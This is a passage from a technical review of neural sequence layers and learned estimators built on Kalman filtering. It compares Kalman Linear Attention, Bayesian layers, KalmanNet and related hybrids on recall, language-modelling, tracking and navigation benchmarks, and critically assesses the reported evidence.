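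Carrying a precision adds computing power in Kalman Linear Attention because each token supplies both the value y and the C and R used to interpret it. When C and R are given separately from the data, the Kalman filter's covariance does not depend on the observed values. In Kalman Linear Attention, changing only y still leaves every precision the same, but a different token usually has a different φ and therefore a different matrix M. Earlier tokens can then change the weight on a later value, as the filler example showed. In one Mamba layer, the weight with which a value enters the state depends only on the current token, apart from the short convolution.

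The proof for diagonal recurrences does not cover this layer either, because its update uses products of these two-by-two matrices. Shaj and colleagues also claim that the layer is beyond TC⁰, but their theorems cover only the form of the update and how to run it in parallel. There is also reason to doubt that the precisions can track permutations indefinitely. Suppose two copies of a channel start with different precisions, both at least as high as the long-run precision without observations, and then receive the same tokens. At each step, the logarithm of the ratio between their precisions shrinks to at most A² times its previous size. The effect of an old estimate on the mean shrinks to at most A times its previous size. Since A is below one, the layer gradually loses information about early tokens, whereas the A₅ task requires it to retain the effect of the first permutation indefinitely.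 If A is close to one, this loss could be slow enough for the layer to succeed at the lengths tested. Training the same network on A₅ with Q = 0 would show whether the nonlinear precision update is responsible for its success, but Shaj and colleagues report this ablation only for other tasks.

### Recall tasks and language models

Shaj and colleagues tested single-layer networks with equal state sizes on those tasks, which are short and synthetic. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

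| Task | Kalman Linear Attention | Same layer with Q = 0 | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a sequence from one vector | 85.03 | 72.91 | 65.53 | 78.35 |
| Recall with keys and values of several tokens | 45.70 | 43.21 | 37.04 | 30.83 |
| Copy selected tokens in order | 90.67 | 75.73 | 90.30 | 80.60 |
| Recall with 20% noise tokens | 99.93 | 100.00 | 99.95 | 99.93 |
| Learn a fixed dictionary | 98.87 | 100.00 | 99.93 | 99.96 |

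Kalman Linear Attention did best on the first three tasks, though its lead over Gated DeltaNet in selective copying was only 0.37 points. Recall among noise tokens was too easy to show differences between these layers, although it seems like a natural test of weighing evidence by its reliability. In a harder recall test with 2,048 tokens, Kalman Linear Attention exceeded 95% accuracy at a width of 256 and beat the other layers. Gated DeltaNet was better at widths of 64 and 128, where it also had a slightly larger state.

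Setting Q to zero lowered accuracy by 15 points in selective copying and by 12 in rebuilding a sequence. Shaj and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the nonlinear gate. But without Q the layer also becomes overconfident, and when they set Q to zero in larger language models, training often failed with numerical errors. A fairer comparison would keep the forgetting and remove only the gain's dependence on history, for instance by fixing the gain at its steady-state value for each level of R.

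They also plotted the variance during selective copying. It generally fell, with sharp spikes at tokens relevant to copying, which they interpret as the layer treating those inputs as especially informative. But in a Kalman filter, an informative observation lowers the posterior variance, so an upward spike would mean the token added little evidence. If the plot shows the variance of the layer's output, a spike could also come from a large query, because the output variance is the squared query divided by λ.

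For language modelling, Shaj and colleagues trained networks with 45 million parameters on 1.8 billion tokens and networks with 180 million on 10.9 billion, once each. These are the average accuracies on eight question-answering and word-prediction benchmarks:

| Network | 45 million | 180 million |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 34.78 | 42.20 |
| Mamba | 37.08 | 42.30 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 36.25 | 41.93 |
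| Kalman Linear Attention | 37.68 | 42.78 |
| Transformer with Kalman Linear Attention as last layer | 38.33 | 44.95 |

The differences among the four pure networks at the larger size are too small to rank them. Every benchmark score is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each benchmark had 500 questions. The sampling error in each average would then be about three-quarters of a point. At the smaller size, Kalman Linear Attention's lead over the transformer comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the transformer scored 37.4%, worse than guessing. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, Kalman Linear Attention scored well below the transformer at both sizes, with 22.4% against 28.8% at the larger size.

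The mixed network is more promising. Replacing just the last attention layer raised the larger transformer's average by 2.75 points, and most of the gain remains if BoolQ is left out. The mixed network also did better on average than transformers whose last layer was Mamba or Gated DeltaNet. In all these networks, each filtering layer passes only its mean to the next, so the precisions affect the result only through the gains.

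### The price of a dense covariance

Kalman Linear Attention has no correlations between memory entries, so evidence about one entry never changes another. Dowling and colleagues keep these correlations in their Bayesian Layer, the exact filter from the previous section. For a memory with D key channels, the costs compare as follows:

| Layer | Extra numbers stored | Work per token | Successive steps for T tokens |
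|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | None | Proportional to memory size | Proportional to log T |
| Kalman Linear Attention | One per memory entry | Proportional to memory size | Proportional to log T |
| Bayesian Layer | D² | Proportional to memory size plus D² | Proportional to T |

With 128 key channels and 128 value channels, both filters double the storage, so the one with the dense covariance takes more time but no more storage than the other. The scan would also work for a dense covariance, but with matrices of size 2D. At D = 128, multiplying two of these matrices by the standard method takes about 17 million scalar multiplications. Dowling and colleagues instead divide the sequence into chunks and process them in order. Within a chunk, they calculate the gains one after another from a list of earlier update directions, which avoids building the whole covariance at each token. Most of the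 remaining work is matrix products that suit graphics processors.

One experiment tested whether the correlations help by training small networks to remember values stored under eight target keys while writing other values under similar keys. During training, the overlap between a target key and its similar key was between 0.6 and 0.8, with at most eight distracting writes per target. When the overlap was raised to 0.98 with 64 distracting writes, the dense layer still recalled 65.0% of the values, a diagonal version recalled 33.9%, and the delta rule, linear attention and gated linear attention recalled almost none. Each target key used a single channel instead of spreading over many, which made the test easier for the diagonal version.

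The advantage is smaller when the network chooses its own keys. On a recall task with 256 associations in 1,024 tokens, four times the longest training sequence, the results in per cent were:

| Layer | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Layer | 69.1 | 94.4 |
| Palimpsa, a Bayesian layer with diagonal uncertainty | 70.1 | 80.5 |
| RWKV-7, a recurrent layer without a covariance | 56.5 | 93.7 |
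| Gated DeltaNet | 41.9 | 86.6 |
| Mamba-2 | 45.6 | 84.3 |

The diagonal layer matched the dense layer at the smaller width, and RWKV-7 nearly matched the dense layer at the larger width. Dowling and colleagues did not include Kalman Linear Attention in these tests.

They also trained language models with about 15 million parameters on Wikipedia text, replacing only the recurrent update in two existing designs. In RWKV-7, the dense filter raised accuracy at completing rare word pairs seen earlier in the text from 60.9% to 63.8%, but perplexity over all words rose from 17.5 to 18.1. In Gated DeltaNet, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 60.1% and perplexity from 18.6 to 18.9. Rare pairs made up only 1.3% of the test tokens, so better recall of them has little effect on overall perplexity.

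In the largest experiment, Dowling and colleagues took a trained Gated DeltaNet with 340 million parameters and replaced four of its 24 recurrent layers with Bayesian Layers. They trained each new layer on texts of 2,048 tokens to imitate the outputs of the layer it replaced. As a control, they kept training the same four layers of the original network. On six tests of finding facts in texts of about 8,000 tokens, the network with Bayesian Layers averaged 25.5% and the control 20.5%, but the Bayesian network's perplexity was 3 to 4% higher. The covariance may not explain the whole gain in retrieval, because the new layers also had 512 memory coordinates per head, twice as many as the layers they replaced.

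## Learned estimators tested on tracking and navigation

Researchers can check an estimate of a drone's position against its true position, whereas a language model has no true state against which to check a layer's estimate. Cameras around a room can record the drone's position to the millimetre while the estimator works from poorer sensors. Learned estimators are usually compared with a Kalman filter that uses an approximate model of the system. *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues, 2024) surveys hybrids that replace part of this filter with a network. Comparing hybrids can show which part of the model reduced accuracy, provided that the researchers tuned the Kalman filter as carefully as the network.

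### Tuning the noise covariances

The smallest change is to learn only Q and R. When some recordings include the true states, engineers usually estimate Q as the covariance of the residuals x(t+1) − A x(t) and R as the covariance of y(t) − C x(t). In *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter*, Greenberg, Mannor and Yannay (2021) instead adjust Q and R by gradient descent to minimise the error of the filter's estimates.

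Both methods lead to the same filter if the model is right. Suppose, however, that an engineer believes that A is 0.5 in the running example, when it is really 0.8. The residuals then contain 0.3 x(t) as well as the disturbance, so their variance is 1.70 instead of 1.36. With R = 2 throughout, the settled filters compare as follows:

| Filter | Q | Gain | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
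| A = 0.5, true disturbance variance | 1.36 | 0.44 | 1.163 |
| A = 0.5, Q estimated from residuals | 1.70 | 0.49 | 1.105 |
| A = 0.5, Q tuned for lowest error | 2.27 | 0.56 | 1.079 |
| A = 0.8, true disturbance variance | 1.36 | 0.50 | 1.000 |

The tuned Q works best because the filter treats the residuals as independent when they are correlated from step to step. It does not equal the variance of any quantity in the system. Tuning recovers about half of the accuracy lost by using the wrong A.

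Greenberg and colleagues simulated a radar that measures a target's position and the speed at which it approaches or recedes. Across five kinds of flight and four versions of the filter, tuning beat estimation in all 20 comparisons, though sometimes by less than 1%. In the simplest scenario, it reduced the standard filter's error by 44%. The model's only flaw in that scenario was that the filter had to interpret the speed reading using a noisy measurement of the target's direction. Tuning compensated by making the filter treat the speed reading as noisier than the instrument was.

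More accurate noise estimates would have reduced the error only slightly. In the most realistic scenario, one version of the filter had an error of 145.6 with estimated covariances, 139.3 with the true measurement covariance and 117.9 after tuning. Tuning also reduced squared error by 18% for predictions of people's positions in videos and by 15% in a simulated self-driving task.

Greenberg and colleagues then added LSTM networks that predicted the target's acceleration and the noise covariances. This version clearly beat the filter with estimated covariances, but the tuned filter, which had no network, was more accurate than both. The tuned filter also performed well on accelerations outside the training range. A network may therefore beat a Kalman filter because only the network was trained to minimise error.

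### Learning the gain

*KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021) keeps the filter's prediction step, with known functions for the motion and the measurement, but computes the gain with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The GRU takes differences as inputs, such as the innovation and the previous correction, and outputs every entry of the gain matrix. Training compares the final estimates with true states and sends the error back through the filter's equations, so it doesn't require the correct gains.

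KalmanNet doesn't need Q or R and doesn't calculate a covariance, so the GRU's memory has to take the covariance's place. For a system with two state variables and two measurements, the main design gives the GRU 80 hidden units, while the Kalman filter's covariance has three distinct numbers.

In one experiment, Revach and colleagues trained networks on 20-step sequences from such a linear system, then tested them on longer sequences with different starting states. The table gives mean squared errors in decibels. Lower is better, and a difference of 10 decibels is a tenfold difference in mean squared error.

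| Estimator | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter with the right model | −21.97 | −21.91 |
| KalmanNet | −21.92 | −21.90 |
| Network that outputs the correction, given differences | −21.92 | −21.88 |
| Network that outputs the correction, without differences | −21.53 | 36.8 |
| Network that outputs the state | −20.98 | 58.14 |

Revach and colleagues conclude that KalmanNet learns to carry out Kalman filtering, while the last two networks do not. But the network in the third row did almost as well without a gain, so the choice of inputs explains most of the success on long sequences. The correct gain also settles to a constant in this system, so KalmanNet could do well over 200 steps by always outputting that constant. The result is therefore weak evidence that the GRU tracks a covariance.

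When the true dynamics included a rotation of 10 or 20 degrees that the model left out, KalmanNet's squared error was about half that of a Kalman filter with the same wrong model, and close to that of a filter with the correct model. Revach and colleagues tuned the competing filters when the model was wrong, usually by grid search. But grid search is practical for only a few parameters, whereas Greenberg and colleagues adjust every entry of Q and R, so better tuning of the Kalman filter might still close part of the gap.

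The nonlinear experiments use the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic. In one of them, the sensor was rotated by one degree without the estimators' knowledge. The errors are again in decibels:

| Estimator | Noise variance 1, right model | Noise variance 1, rotated sensor | Noise variance 0.001, right model | Noise variance 0.001, rotated sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | −10.45 | −9.80 | −40.39 | −18.57 |
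| KalmanNet | −9.79 | −9.63 | −39.68 | −34.04 |

KalmanNet was slightly less accurate than the extended Kalman filter when the filter had the right model. But when the sensor was precise and rotated by one degree, KalmanNet's squared error was about 35 times lower than the filter's. The Lorenz coordinates are typically around ten, so this rotation shifts a reading by roughly 0.2, which is small compared with noise of standard deviation 1 but large compared with noise of standard deviation 0.03. KalmanNet was trained on trajectories of 100 steps and kept this advantage over 1,000 steps.

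The extended filter's results with the right model also depended on tuning. When given the true noise covariances, it lost track of the system and its error exceeded 30 decibels. Revach and colleagues had to search for a better Q to make it a usable baseline.

Unlike a Kalman gain, a gain that depends on the data can produce any desired correction as long as the innovation is not zero. If the innovation in the running example is 2 and the best correction is 0.3, a network can output a gain of 0.15, whatever the uncertainty is. KalmanNet's success with a rotated sensor therefore shows that its corrections compensate for the misalignment, but not that its gains reflect a posterior covariance.

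Revach and colleagues tested KalmanNet on real data by estimating a Segway robot's position from its speed readings alone, the undetectable case described earlier. KalmanNet's squared error was about half that of a tuned Kalman filter, which did hardly better than adding up the speeds. The test used one 277-second stretch from the same drive as the training data.

### When the noise changes after training

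In *Recursive KalmanNet*, Falcon, Mortada and colleagues (2025) study a successor that also estimates the error covariance, using a second GRU. They test it on noisy position readings of an object moving in a line at nearly constant speed. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.35 for the first 75 steps and 1.75 afterwards. They train one network on this pattern and two others only on sequences with constant noise. The standard deviation in each constant-noise sequence is either 0.6 or 1.5 for one of these two networks, and either 0.19 or 1.91 for the other.

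The table gives errors in decibels shortly before and after the change. The normalised error is the squared error divided by the covariance that the estimator reports. It should average 2 because there are two state variables.

| Estimator | Error, step 70 | Error, step 80 | Normalised, step 70 | Normalised, step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter given the true noise | −14 | −9.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
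| Kalman filter with R fixed at 1 | −12 | −4.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Network trained on the change | −14 | −8.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Network trained on 0.6 or 1.5 | −14 | −4.2 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Network trained on 0.19 or 1.91 | −14 | −4.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Falcon and colleagues emphasise that all three networks detect the change and eventually reach near-optimal gains. They describe the last two as similar in accuracy to the first. That is true at step 70, but at step 80 the last two had squared errors about 2.4 times as large as the first's, and slightly larger than those of a filter that never adjusts its gain.

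The networks' slow reaction is to be expected from their training. When each sequence has one of two constant noise levels, the optimal estimator is Magill's mixture of two filters. After 75 quiet readings, a mixture built for levels of 0.6 and 1.5 would assign such a high probability to the lower level that it would need more than 20 noisy readings to favor the higher one. Reacting faster would not have helped the networks on any of their training sequences.

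The reported covariances adapted less well than the gains. At step 70, they were too large for the network trained only on noise of 0.6 or more, and too small for the one whose training included noise of 0.19. Such errors matter in navigation, where a user may need to know how far the estimate could be from the truth.

### Learning the observation model

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, and nobody can write down C for it. *Backprop KF* (Haarnoja, Ajay and colleagues, 2016) trains a convolutional network, a standard design for images, to turn each image into a low-dimensional reading and its covariance R. A Kalman filter with known dynamics then combines the readings. As with KalmanNet, the training error passes back through the filter, so the network learns to output a large R when the image is uninformative.

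One task was to track a red disk that other disks often hid. With 100 training sequences, the filter trained jointly with its image network had a root-mean-square error of 0.054, compared with 0.141 for the better of two LSTM networks. A filter trained separately from its image network, with a constant measurement-noise covariance R, had an error of 0.116. It learned to give little weight to every image and relied almost entirely on its motion model. The disks followed the linear-Gaussian dynamics given to the filters, whereas the LSTMs had to learn those dynamics.

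The second task was to estimate a car's movement from video in KITTI, a dataset recorded on real roads. All the networks trained on 100-step sequences, and one test set also included sequences of up to 800 steps. The table shows position error per metre travelled, after training on ten drives:

| Estimator | 100 steps | 100 to 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Backprop KF | 0.206 | 0.180 |
| Filter and image network trained separately | 0.227 | 0.220 |
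| LSTM with 256 units | 0.263 | 0.423 |

The separately trained filter also handled the longer sequences, so most of the advantage over the LSTM on those comes from the known motion model. Training the parts together and letting R vary improved results by a further 9% on the short sequences and 18% on the mixed ones.

### Learning the latent space or the prior

In Backprop KF, the filter's state still consists of positions and velocities. Becker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Kalman Networks*, let training choose the state as well. An encoder network turns each observation into a long vector of features with a variance for each feature, and the filter runs in this learned space. Its transition matrix is a blend of several learned matrices, with proportions that depend on the current estimate. (This design and Recursive KalmanNet share the abbreviation RKN, but little else.)

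Becker and colleagues avoid inverting large matrices by pairing each feature with one memory unit and tracking only the two variances and the covariance within each pair. The filter needs the covariance to update the memory units because the encoder never measures them directly, just as the radar never measures the aircraft's speed. They set all other correlations to zero, so the filter is approximate even within its own space, though training can favour features for which the approximation does little harm. They report slightly better predictions than LSTM and GRU networks, and much more accurate estimates of uncertainty.

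*DANSE* (Ghosh, Honoré and Chatterjee) learns the prior, the distribution of the state just before a reading arrives. A recurrent network computes the prior's mean and covariance from past observations, and the standard Kalman correction then combines the prior with the new reading, using known C and R. The corrected estimate is not fed back into the network, so the only recurrence is in the network's hidden state.

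DANSE can train without true states by maximising the probability of the observations. But that probability depends only on the prior for the part of the state observed through C. If the radar reports only distance, changing the network's prior for the aircraft's speed doesn't change the training objective, so the network cannot learn to estimate speed. A Kalman filter avoids this problem because its motion model links speed to later distances. Ghosh and colleagues report that DANSE performs competitively with Kalman-type filters and KalmanNet on simulated systems.

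### Learning the dynamics and the gain

KalmanNet needs a motion model, even if it is a poor one. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (Oh, Park and colleagues, September 2026) removes this requirement. In its Blind-KalmanNet, one GRU network outputs a transition matrix at each step and another outputs the gain. Both train on true states, and the relation between state and observation is known.

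Oh and colleagues' main version adds a Koopman model, which makes nonlinear motion linear by adding coordinates. For example, suppose x becomes 0.8x at each step and u becomes 0.5u + x². The second rule is nonlinear, but adding x² as a third coordinate makes all three rules linear, since x² becomes 0.64x² at each step. They train a network to find useful extra coordinates, along with a fixed matrix that moves the coordinates forward. They then freeze both and train the two GRU networks to correct the predictions and supply the gain.

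They first tested a linear system that rotates by 18 degrees per step, training on 40 steps and testing on 80:

| Estimator | Squared error above the exact filter's |
|---|---|
| Koopman version | 0% |
| Kalman filter with A fitted by regression, given Q and R | 1% |
| DANSE | 7% |
| Blind-KalmanNet | 13% |
| Mamba | 28% |
| Simple recurrent network | About 67 times the error |

The Koopman version has about 397,000 weights, while the regression fits four numbers, so the results on this system give little reason to prefer the network. The test also used only ten sequences. On the Lorenz system with direct observations, training used 60 steps and testing used 2,000. Both new methods came close to a KalmanNet that was given the dynamics, and DANSE did about as well as the Koopman version. With nonlinear observations, the new methods clearly outperformed DANSE.

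The most informative test used recorded drone flights with radio measurements of position. Training used 39 segments of 30 seconds each, and testing used three flights of 100 seconds each.

| Estimator | Source of the prediction | Source of the gain | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | One fitted matrix | Hand-tuned covariances | 14.7 cm |
| KalmanNet | The same fitted matrix | Learned | 13.2 cm |
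| Blind-KalmanNet | Learned, varies over time | Learned | 11.7 cm |
| Koopman version | Koopman model plus correction | Learned | 11.1 cm |
| DANSE | Network's prior | Computed from R | 16.2 cm |
| Mamba | No separate prediction | No explicit gain | 16.2 cm |

The first four rows change roughly one part at a time. Learning the gain reduced the error by 10%, letting the transition matrix vary reduced it by another 11%, and using the Koopman model reduced it by another 5%. The first step is the weakest evidence for using a network, because it lowered the squared error by 15 to 18%, about what Greenberg and colleagues gained in their video and self-driving tasks by tuning Q and R alone. With three test flights, the 5% reduction could also be due to chance.

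In all these tests, Oh and colleagues changed only the sequence length between training and testing, so the results do not show how the methods would respond to the kind of change in noise that slowed Recursive KalmanNet.

### Networks without a built-in filter

The networks that learned everything gave very uneven results. On linear systems, the simple recurrent networks of Revach et al. and Oh et al. failed badly on sequences longer than their training sequences, but Mamba came within 28% of the exact filter on the rotating system. The failures therefore reflect particular designs and inputs more than the limits of what an unconstrained network can learn.

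A good score does not show what the network computes. For the rotating system, the covariance recursion shows that the best rule using only the last four readings has a squared error about 21% above the steady-state filter's. Mamba's error is 28% above the filter's, so its score is not evidence that it carries an estimate forward over many steps. Determining whether it runs a filter or uses only a short window of readings would require the intervention tests from earlier sections. The hybrids cannot show whether a network learns to filter, because their designers built the filter's steps into them.
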